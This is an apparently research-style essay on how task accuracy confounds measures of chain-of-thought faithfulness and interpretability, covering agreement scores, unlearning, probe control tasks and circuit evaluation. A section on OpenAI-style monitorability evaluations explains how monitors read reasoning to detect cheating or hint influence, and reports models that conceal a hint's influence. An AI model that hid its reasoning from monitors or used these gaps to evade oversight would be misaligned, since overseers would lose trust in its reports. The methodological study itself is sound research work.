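Reordering the options reduced the smallest Pythia model's agreement from 99.4% to 25.0%, the rate expected if a model chose among four options by letter alone. The same change lowered the largest Llama model's agreement by less than 2 points. Both Pythia models were close to chance accuracy, so the steep left side of the V reflects a difference between two models that couldn't do the task, and is not evidence that one reasoned more faithfully than the other.

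TruthfulQA is an even clearer example because, in its original order, the correct option is always A. The smallest Pythia model scored 100% without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 26% when Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options.

Correcting for letter preference made the link with accuracy much stronger. Each point in the analysis is one model on one set of questions. A straight line through the points explained 2.5% of the variation in raw agreement ($R^2 = 0.025$) but 74% of the variation in normalised agreement ($R^2 = 0.740$). When the options were in a different order for the two attempts, it explained 86.2%. The raw correlation was weak because the relationship is V-shaped, with high agreement both among models that repeat a letter and among models that are usually right.

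The FLAN-T5 results need some caution. In the appendix, the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters have the same figures, to two decimal places, on ARC Easy in its original order. Two of these models also have the same figures on ARC Challenge. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to match this exactly, so some rows may be copies of others. The Pythia and Llama results in the table don't depend on these rows.

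### The divisor also depends on accuracy

The normalised score has its own built-in link to accuracy, as two extreme cases show. A model that always picks A has an agreement of 1 and repeats its letter every time, so it scores 1/1 = 1. A perfectly accurate model also has an agreement of 1, but shuffling four options leaves the correct one at the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so this model scores about 1/0.25 = 4.

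The table adds three models between these extremes, under the assumptions that they have no letter preference, that they are equally accurate with and without reasoning, and that their two attempts at a question are independent, with errors spread evenly over the wrong options.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Agreement | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
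| Guesses at random | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fairly accurate | 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Accurate | 80% | 0.65 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| Always right | 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

The normalised score treats the letter-picker and the guesser alike, as Bentham and colleagues intended. But it also rises with accuracy, even though the calculation includes no assumption about whether any of these models used its chain of thought.

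The result holds without assuming independence. Suppose a model is 95% accurate with reasoning, and also 95% accurate without it under both orders of the options. Reordering the options leaves the correct letter unchanged on about 25% of questions. On the rest, the model can repeat its letter only if it is wrong under at least one order, which can happen on at most 10% of questions. The divisor is therefore at most about 0.35. Agreement between answers with and without reasoning is at least 0.90, so the normalised score is at least 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6, and the model can't score as low as one that guesses.

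The paper's appendix doesn't list the divisors, but its accuracies allow a rough check. Without reasoning, Llama 2 70B was 92.4% accurate on ARC Easy in the original order and 93.1% in a shuffled one, so its divisor is at most about 0.40 and its normalised score is at least 2.3. The smallest Pythia model repeated its letter almost every time, so its score should be close to 1. A chart in the appendix also fits this derivation, showing that after shuffling, larger models repeat the letter less often and the answer more often.

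Some of the 74% is therefore a consequence of how the score works, and that part isn't evidence that accurate models reason less faithfully. Bentham and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion for different reasons. They thought the correlation was too neat for something as complicated as faithfulness, rejected the idea that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning, and advised against using changes in answers to measure faithfulness.

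They also suggested that capable models might store the information from their reasoning steps in their parameters and use it even when they don't write the steps down. If so, such models really would depend less on the text, although the text could still describe their reasoning correctly.

### Why a covariate is the wrong repair

It helps to separate faithfulness, $F$, from the agreement score, $A$, that is supposed to reflect it. If larger models need written reasoning less and therefore use it less, accuracy is a mediator of a real change:

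$$\text{size} \rightarrow \text{accuracy} \rightarrow F \rightarrow A.$$

If accuracy only limits how often answers can change, it contaminates the measure and leaves faithfulness alone:

$$\text{size} \rightarrow \text{accuracy} \rightarrow A \leftarrow F.$$

Confounding, for instance by differences between developers' training recipes, would be a separate problem, and removing it would not remove the contamination. Even a perfect randomised experiment on model size, which would correctly estimate the effect on $A$, could still be wrong about the effect on $F$.

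Adding accuracy to a regression could remove some of the contamination if all the models had middling accuracy, accuracy's effect on the score were close to linear, and accuracy had no effect on faithfulness itself. If accuracy does affect faithfulness, the regression removes that effect too, and researchers can't tell how much of the adjustment was contamination because they observe only $A$.

More seriously, highly accurate models leave almost nothing to adjust. Two models could answer every question correctly, with and without reasoning, even if one takes its answer from that reasoning and would follow a bad argument to a wrong conclusion, while the other ignores it. Both would have an accuracy of 1 and an agreement of 1, so no regression on these numbers can distinguish them.

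When accuracy is near 100%, the score still varies but means little. If a model is 96% accurate on both attempts, agreement must lie between 92% and 100%. On a test of 500 questions, an agreement of 96% would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, or 11% of that range. Rescaling each model's score to its possible range would magnify this noise. The score would also still be hard to interpret, because agreement within the range depends on whether the model makes its mistakes on the same questions both times, and those could simply be the hardest questions.

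Some papers, such as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), score only the questions that a model answers correctly, but this selects the data on performance. A better measure would stay informative when a model is always right. One way is to change the reasoning so that a model that relied on it would give a different answer. For example, in another of their tests, Lanham and colleagues had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, let the original model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed.

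This test could separate the two perfect models, because the one that follows the text would now give wrong answers. Accuracy on the original questions no longer limits the result. Performance could still matter, since a capable model may notice the mistake and correct it, but researchers can study that behaviour in the transcripts. Lanham and colleagues didn't run this test across all their model sizes. To save computing power, they used the same-answer test instead, which had predicted the other results well across sets of questions on their largest model.

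### Erasing a reasoning step from the model

Changing the text of a model's reasoning shows whether its answer depends on that text, but not whether the model also uses the same information internally, the possibility Bentham and colleagues raised. They proposed finding the parameters that store the content of a reasoning step, altering them, and comparing the effect on the answer with the effect of altering random parameters.

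Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) developed a test along these lines in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, which Marasović also co-wrote. They use machine unlearning, further training meant to remove particular information, to erase a reasoning step from the model's parameters. If the model's answer then changes, that is evidence that it relied on the information in the step. They call this parametric faithfulness. An accurate model can score high on this test, because the erasure can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

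Erasing information can also damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with the step. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses two checks that Tutek and colleagues devised. Efficacy measures whether the erasure worked, by how much less probable the model now finds the step:

$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Specificity is the share of other questions of the same kind on which the model's answer stays the same. For example, if erasing steps changed 30% of the target answers but specificity were 95%, general damage might account for about 5 of the 30 percentage points.

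That estimate could be too low for a weak model. If a model only slightly prefers one option, almost any change to its parameters may flip the answer, and less accurate models probably have more of these weak preferences. One way to test for this is to erase an irrelevant passage of similar length and ask the same question. The difference between the two flip rates would be a better score than the first rate alone, because both depend on how strongly the model preferred its original answer.

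### Control tasks in probing

Researchers who use probes have the most experience with controls of this kind. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a model's activations. High accuracy might mean that the activations contain the property in a usable form, or only that the probe was powerful enough to learn the task by itself.

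Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these explanations by giving the probe a task with no linguistic content. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech, and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as

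$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A small neural network trained on activations from ELMo, an early language model, predicted parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, and a simpler linear probe reached 97.2%. But the network also predicted the random labels with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe. Its selectivity, the difference between its two accuracies, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

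The control also changed which of two ELMo layers looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe memorise. Controlling for probe size couldn't have revealed this, because the same probe memorised more easily on one layer than on the other.

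Selectivity has problems too, because it depends on probe settings that researchers have to tune. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that doesn't need this tuning, which is the number of bits it would take to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer if the probe has to memorise many arbitrary labels.

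*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave a misleading ranking. Its method, which prompts a language model to label the words, reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. The random labels depend on the word, and activations contain information about which word it is, so the control score partly reflects the activations. Hewitt and Liang's reasoning assumes that success on the control can come only from the probe.

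Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy. Researchers now tailor the control more to each study. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences and found that control probes did no better than predictions based only on position in the sequence. On one task with two possible labels, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes were almost perfect.

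*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a problem closer to the one with accuracy. Its probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a chain of thought will help a model that is answering directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on success labels shuffled only among states at the same position. These probes could still use position, but had no other genuine pattern to learn.

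All 50 real probes did better than these controls. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their average advantage was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could use the same design to test whether a probe for faithfulness merely recognises easy questions. They would shuffle the faithfulness labels among questions the model answers with equal accuracy, then see how much of the probe's success remained.

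## Separating or filtering answers by correctness

If someone has judged the faithfulness of every answer, a study can separate the right answers from the wrong ones and compare faithfulness within each group. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge the faithfulness of chains of thought from four language models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts couldn't observe how a model had reached its answer, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. They judged a chain of thought unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, or if its steps had no real connection to the question or the answer.

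Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, analysed 1,303 chains of thought from a later release of the data:

| Answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 | 13.6% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45.3% |

Wrong answers make up 39% of all answers but 69% of the unfaithful reasoning. Some of this concentration may come from the labelling. The experts probably knew which answers were right, and a break in the logic, which their rules can count as unfaithful, also tends to produce a wrong answer. In the counts Shen and colleagues originally published, wrong answers accounted for only 52% of the unfaithful reasoning.

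### Detecting unfaithful reasoning within each group

Angdembay and colleagues asked whether automated detectors of unfaithful reasoning do more than spot wrong answers. They scored each detector by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random unfaithful chain of thought as more suspicious than a random faithful one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

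A detector that knows only whether the answer is wrong already does fairly well. The counts above allow 340 × 963 = 327,420 pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful chain of thought. In 48.5% of the pairs, the unfaithful one has a wrong answer and the faithful one a right answer, so the detector ranks them correctly. In another 42.3%, both answers are right or both are wrong, which is a tie. The AUROC is therefore

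$$0.485 + \frac{0.423}{2} \approx 0.70.$$

Angdembay and colleagues report that a detector that uses the answer key scored 0.696 on the 633 chains of thought on which they could run every detector, and 0.703 on the full set. Nobody could use this detector in practice, because it needs the correct answers, but no formula-based detector beat it. A language model judge beat it without seeing the correct answers, scoring 0.782 on the full set.

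The next table gives the results within each group. The judge's figures are for the full set and the others for the smaller one.

| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a step (reversed) | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Change in the likely answer between steps (reversed) | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Number of steps without support in earlier text | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
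| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Language-model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

All five detectors do better than chance on right answers. On wrong answers, only the judge clearly does, and it does worse than on right ones. Correctness doesn't vary within either group, so it can't produce these results. Angdembay and colleagues conclude that the formula-based detectors mostly detect whether an answer is correct. That seems too strong for right answers, where the first detector does slightly better than overall, but it is a fair warning about relying on the overall figures.

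Stratifying also helped Angdembay and colleagues explain why the first detector's results were reversed. This detector removes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes. A large change is supposed to mean that the model relied on its reasoning, but unfaithful chains of thought had larger changes on average. Used as intended, the detector has an AUROC of 0.349, well below chance. The reversal is clear among right answers (0.333) but not among wrong ones (0.470, compatible with chance). Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas removing a step more easily disrupts a justification for an answer chosen in advance.

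They checked this with a second set of data that didn't depend on the experts. They took questions that a model had got wrong, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the chains of thought in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. For comparison, they used questions the model had solved unaided, so every answer in both groups was right. The step-removal detector again did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. However, the two groups contained different questions, and a model can presumably recover a missing step more easily on a question it can solve unaided, so this test is not fully independent.

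### Comparing models with different accuracy

The same data show what happens when researchers compare models separately on right and wrong answers. Take two invented models that both reason unfaithfully on 13.6% of their right answers and 45.3% of their wrong ones. If one is 80% accurate and the other 50%, their overall rates of unfaithful reasoning are

$$0.80 \times 13.6\% + 0.20 \times 45.3\% \approx 20\%,$$

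$$0.50 \times 13.6\% + 0.50 \times 45.3\% \approx 29\%.$$

The two models have the same rate within each group, so stratifying removes the whole gap. Standardisation summarises this in a single number by applying the same mix of right and wrong answers to both models. If 65% of answers were right, for example, both models would have a rate of 24.7%.

Removing the gap is correct if the question is whether the models reason differently when they are equally right or wrong. It is also correct if a company can catch every wrong answer before a customer sees it, as it might with software that has thorough tests, because 13.6% of the answers customers receive from either model would then have unfaithful reasoning behind them. It is incorrect if the company can't catch wrong answers and wants to know how often customers will encounter unfaithful reasoning, because they will encounter it about 95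 more times per 1,000 questions with the less accurate model.

A difference in accuracy can also hide a difference in reasoning. On a set of algebra problems, Shen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was 88.6% accurate and Llama-3.1-8B 75.3%. If both models had the average rates of unfaithful reasoning in the original data (23.4% for right answers and 51.9% for wrong ones), Llama's overall rate would be about 4 points higher than Qwen's. Instead, it was 4 points lower, at 22.0% against 26.0%. Unless the gap is due to chance, Qwen must have reasoned unfaithfully more often than Llama on right answers, wrong answers or both.

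When models differ within the groups of right and wrong answers, the standardised result depends on the mix of the two. Suppose one model is unfaithful on 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and another on 20% and 40%. The first model has the lower overall rate if 80% of answers are right (18% against 24%), but the higher rate if only 20% are right (42% against 36%). A study that reports only a standardised score should state the mix it used and explain why that mix suits the question.

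### When stratifying creates a difference

Stratifying by correctness can also make models look different when they aren't. A model may answer correctly because it already knows the answer or because it works it out in its chain of thought. Correctness is then a collider, since both knowledge and the reasoning process affect it.

Suppose two more invented models, E and F, each reason faithfully on 60 of 100 questions. Without reasoning, model E can answer 80 of the questions correctly and model F only 20. Whether a model can answer a question without reasoning doesn't affect how likely it is to reason faithfully on it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that faithful reasoning always leads to a correct answer, and that unfaithful reasoning does so only when the model could have answered correctly without reasoning.

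| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, knows the answer (right) | 48 | 12 |
| Faithful, doesn't know it (right) | 12 | 48 |
| Unfaithful, knows the answer (right) | 32 | 8 |
| Unfaithful, doesn't know it (wrong) | 8 | 32 |
| Unfaithful share of all answers | 40% | 40% |
| Unfaithful share of right answers | 34.8% | 11.8% |

Among right answers, model E looks about three times as unfaithful as model F, because it knows most of the answers it didn't really work out. Those answers are right and stay in the group, while most of model F's are wrong and drop out. Looking at wrong answers doesn't correct the impression, because all of them are unfaithful in both models. This assumes that faithful reasoning always succeeds, but the gap among right answers would still be 22 points if such reasoning succeeded only 80% of the time when the model didn't know the answer.

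A researcher could avoid this by measuring knowledge separately, for instance by asking each question without allowing reasoning, and then comparing answers given with the same level of knowledge. That would only partly work, because a model can also guess the right answer without reasoning.

Despite this risk, difficulty is a reason to separate answers by correctness. Shen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning on 18% of easy logic questions and 38% of hard ones, and models also get hard questions wrong more often. Comparing answers within each group therefore removes some of the influence of difficulty. But giving models the same questions and comparing them question by question controls for difficulty without selecting answers based on how the models performed.

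### Keeping only right answers

Some studies discard wrong answers altogether. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive how much this changes a score. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer passes the faithfulness test and 0 if not, and let $C$ be 1 if the original answer is right. The score among right answers minus the score among all answers is

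$$\Delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)},$$

where the covariance on top measures how far passing the test and being right go together. The formula requires no assumptions about causes. Filtering changes nothing if the two are unrelated or if the model is always right.

Pan and Pan tested four models on arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. They then changed one intermediate value and posed the altered problem separately. A model passed if it gave the correct new answer.

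| Model | Accuracy | Pass rate, all problems | Pass rate, right answers only | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 |

GLM-5.3 was right on 51.5% of the problems and both right and passing on 29.9%. The covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.038, and dividing by 0.515 gives the gap of 7.4 points. Filtering raised the scores of the two less accurate models most, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from first place to third. The differences among the top three could be due to chance, but the reordering shows that a filter can change a ranking without any change in the models.

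These results are weaker evidence about faithfulness than about filtering. A model passes the test by solving a slightly different problem, so the pass rate is nearly a second measure of accuracy. The test doesn't involve reading the chain of thought. Pan and Pan also counted missing answers as failures, which made the gaps larger.

Pan and Pan tried to explain the gap. For GLM-5.3, differences between problems with more and fewer steps accounted for 43% of it, and the rest remained unexplained. The collider explanation requires models to reach some answers by a shortcut that bypasses their reasoning, but they detected no shortcuts in these runs. In a simulation with shortcuts, filtering reversed a large difference between two models, raising one's score from a true value of 45% to 50% and lowering the other's from 70% to 31%. The simulation assumed that reasoning without a shortcut almost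 never gives the right answer, so it shows only that such a reversal is possible.

They recommend scoring every answer whenever the test allows it. Many studies use tests that don't allow it, and these studies filter answers in different ways. Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found some that kept only correct answers for one analysis but not for another. Tutek and colleagues, who developed the test that erases reasoning steps, kept questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, whether or not that answer was correct.

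### Circuits that explain only successes

Studies of circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a task, have a better reason to filter. In choosing models for their benchmark *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues reason that analyzing how a model does a task is generally meaningful only if the model can do it well.

The part of *MIB* that discards wrong answers tests whether researchers have found where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the 1 carried in adding 17 and 25. They replace the supposed carry with its value from another sum, 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If they have found the right place, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. But a model that couldn't add 17 and 25 might fail to answer 32 even if they had found the right place, so including that sum would confuse the model's mistakes with the researchers'.

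An explanation of how a model adds must be based on cases where it adds correctly, but may not cover the model's failures. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending this part of the benchmark to failures.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits with the full model separately on sentences the model got right and sentences it got wrong. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model, and its task was to choose between two names. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John gives an apple to someone, the right choice is Mary. The researchers tested circuits from four sources, replacing everything outside each circuit with average activations. The circuits made the same choice as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Because there were only two names, a circuit chose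 the right one whenever its choice differed from the model's wrong choice.

An overall score would almost completely hide this. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of these sentences wrong, so a circuit that matches 99.5% of its right answers and 15.2% of its errors agrees with it 98.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues added 63 components to a circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand. On new sentences, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Much of what caused the errors was therefore outside the original circuit.

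Comparisons of right and wrong answers are also confounded, because errors are often close calls, which a small disturbance can change. One circuit for Llama-3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of its right answers to difficult science questions and 54.9% of its wrong ones. Agreement was only 46.7% on right answers that were equally close calls, so the apparent weakness on errors disappeared. For GPT-2 small, the gap remained after the same matching. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on right and wrong answers separately, which is more informative than either a filter or an average.

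### Filters in OpenAI's evaluations

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) introduced three types of evaluation for monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor, usually another language model, can detect something about a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them, one type looks for properties of a model's actions or output, such as cheating on a coding task. The other two each use a different filter to select which answers to score.

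In process evaluations, the monitor looks for a valid route to the solution, and only correct answers count. The questions have few known solutions, so a correct answer implies that the model used one of them. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model tried a known solution and made a mistake or never tried one. Filtering out wrong answers therefore makes sense, but it prevents these evaluations from measuring how often the monitor reports a solution that the model didn't use. It also leaves mostly easy questions for a weak model but both easy and hard questions for a strong one. If hard questions make models write out more of their working, the strong model will look easier to monitor even if both models would write equally clear reasoning on the same question.

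The hint-based evaluations keep only questions where adding a hint reliably changes a model's answers, whether or not those answers are right. Let $p_0$ be how often the model gives the hinted answer without the hint and $p_1$ how often with it. The hint must be responsible for at least a share

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the hinted answers, although nobody knows which ones. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in a share $q$ of them, its score is $q/R$, up to a maximum of 1. Fu and colleagues proved that this score is only an upper limit on how often the monitor detects answers that the hint really caused. The true rate $r$ satisfies

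$$\max\left(0, \frac{q + R - 1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{q}{R}\right).$$

If a hint raises the rate of an answer from 20% to 40%, then $R$ is 0.5. A monitor that reports influence in half of the hinted answers gets a perfect score, but it could have missed every answer that the hint caused. If the rate instead rises from 2% to 40%, the same monitor scores 0.53 and must have caught at least 47% of the answers that the hint caused. Requiring a strong effect is therefore a good way to make the score informative.

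The cost is that few questions remain. In 2026, a separate team ran the hint-based test on three DeepSeek models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On average, the following shares of questions passed the filter:

| Questions | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 5% | 3% | 3% |

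AIME has only 90 questions in this test, so each model's score is based on about 20 of them. OpenAI's rules exclude a set of questions if fewer than 10% pass, which would rule out MATH for all three models. The questions that pass also differ from model to model, so two models with similar pass rates can still be scored on different questions. *MonitorBench*, a later benchmark, has a similar score, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) averages it over every question where the added information had any positive effect. This keeps more questions, but some of them will pass by chance.

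The defence of filtering in circuit studies also applies here, because a model has no influence to acknowledge if the hint had no effect. But the filter can change which model looks better. The comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron-Nano-9B counts only answers that the hint changed. Young found that hints changed 41.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 24.9% of Nemotron's. DeepSeek-R1 failed to acknowledge the hint in 25.2% of those cases, or about 10.4% of all questions with hints. Nemotron failed to acknowledge it in 39.1% of its cases, or about 9.7% of all questions with hints. DeepSeek-R1 is more likely to acknowledge a hint that influenced it, but a user whose questions contained such hints would encounter unacknowledged influence about equally often with either model.

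## Correlations between performance and interpretability across existing models

When researchers compare whole models, each model supplies only one interpretability score and one performance measure, and a study may include fewer than ten models. Studies of image models show how much the result can depend on the number of models and on how researchers score them.

### From nine image models to 835

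In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger models and larger training sets make individual units easier to understand. A unit is a neuron or a similarly small part of a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about units from nine models.

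With natural images as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, while the models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, ranged from about 60% to 85%. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, but its interpretability score was slightly lower. When the examples were synthetic images, interpretability scores fell as accuracy rose.

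In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that compares images for similarity (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*). On the earlier models, its average scores correlated at 0.98 with the human scores. They then scored more than 70 million units from 835 models and found that more accurate models had less interpretable units. With so many models, this correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but a common cause is plausible. They also found that a layer's width affects how interpretable its units are, and width may affect accuracy too.

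*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result using another automated method. A separate model judges the images that activate each unit, for instance on whether they share a clear theme. By this measure, smaller, less accurate convolutional networks (an older type of image model) usually score lower on interpretability, as do vision transformers. The direction of the correlation may therefore depend on which interpretability score is used.

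### Six models and a weak test

Colin and colleagues used human participants to compare six vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a grid of patches. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, which developers train for many uses. The analysis included about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

They used two protocols. One was the task in which participants click where they expect a feature to respond. In the other, participants described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how well each description matched the images that activated the feature and how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

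The larger of the two models trained on labels had a median clicking score of 86 out of 100. The four foundation models, which are about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. These differences are too large to be due to chance. To find out what might explain them, Colin and colleagues calculated rank correlations across the six models:

| Property of the model | Clicking score | Description matches images | Descriptions agree |
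|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at grouping parts of an object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Match with people's broad categories | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

None of the correlations in the first three rows is statistically significant. For ImageNet accuracy and the clicking score, for example, the p-value is 0.333. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and task performance are largely independent, but six models can't show that. The rank correlation for six models without ties is

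$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. It has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Starting from a perfect match between the rankings, swapping two separate pairs of neighbouring models gives 0.89, and swapping three gives 0.83, which is no longer significant. A very strong relationship could therefore fail the test. The 95% interval around −0.48 runs from roughly −0.93 to 0.55.

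The six correlations with ImageNet accuracy and with performance at outlining objects are all negative. They come from the same six models, so they are not independent evidence, but they fit the negative relationship among the 835 models at least as well as they fit no relationship. The correlations with people's broad categories would also narrowly miss the threshold of 0.89. Locality, which measures how concentrated a feature's activity is in one part of an image, passes it for two of the three scores.

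Three of the six models, CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, have about the same ImageNet accuracy, but CLIP's clicking score is about 8 points higher than those of the other two. Something other than ImageNet accuracy must therefore affect the score. Locality is a plausible explanation, because a feature that responds to a small region gives people something definite to point at.

The models differ in their training data as well as their style of training, so it would take more evidence to show that style of training explains the lead of the model trained on labels.

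### Correcting for answers by elimination

Colin and colleagues designed the clicking task because they suspected a flaw in the older task, in which participants choose between two images. A participant who has seen the images that activate a unit least can sometimes rule out one option without knowing what the unit responds to.

To test this, they repeated the older task for two of the original nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal little about the unit. If elimination were impossible, participants would be right about half the time. They did better than that, and by different amounts for the two models:

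| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Subtracting the baselines reverses the original order and puts ViT-B/32 ahead. Colin and colleagues take this as evidence that the original scores are not comparable between models. They are right, but the new order is uncertain because the 3.4-point lead would have a standard error of about 1.9 points even if every response were independent.

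The lead also depends on subtraction. Suppose that participants know what a unit responds to in a share $k$ of trials, and otherwise succeed at the baseline rate $g$. Their overall score is then $p = k + (1 - k)g$, so

$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}.$$

This formula gives the last row of the table, where the two models are nearly tied. It is the better correction if people use elimination only when they don't understand the unit, because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement.

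Either correction is easier to justify than an adjustment for capability. The baseline shows how well people can do on the test without the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Colin and colleagues measured this directly by taking that knowledge away, rather than inferring it from a correlation across models. Correcting for the baseline also preserves any real effect of a model's accuracy on its interpretability. An adjustment for ImageNet accuracy would remove that effect and could still leave the advantage people get from elimination.

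The automated scores for the 835 models may have the same flaw. The program chooses between two images partly by how much they resemble the least activating examples, so it too can succeed by elimination. Its close agreement with human scores doesn't rule this out, because the humans did the same task.

### What parameter count stands for

Some researchers adjust for a model's size instead of its performance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four measures of how similarly a language model represents different languages. The same question about adjustment applies to these measures, although they describe a model's internals and a high value doesn't mean that the model is easy to understand.

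Holmström and colleagues tested which measure best predicts transfer, meaning how well a model performs a task in other languages after training on it in English. They used 21 models from five families, with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. Larger models might have both more sharing and better transfer, which would make the two correlate even if neither affected the other. They therefore calculated partial rank correlations that controlled for the logarithm of the parameter count.

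| Measure of sharing | Correlation with transfer | Controlling for size | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby words from different languages (ILO) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| Similar activity of each neuron (ANC) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Overlap between language clusters (GMM dominance) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| Overall geometric similarity (CKA) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Size is a reasonable control here, because developers set it before training and it may well affect both sharing and transfer. For the same reason, a study of training methods could adjust for size.

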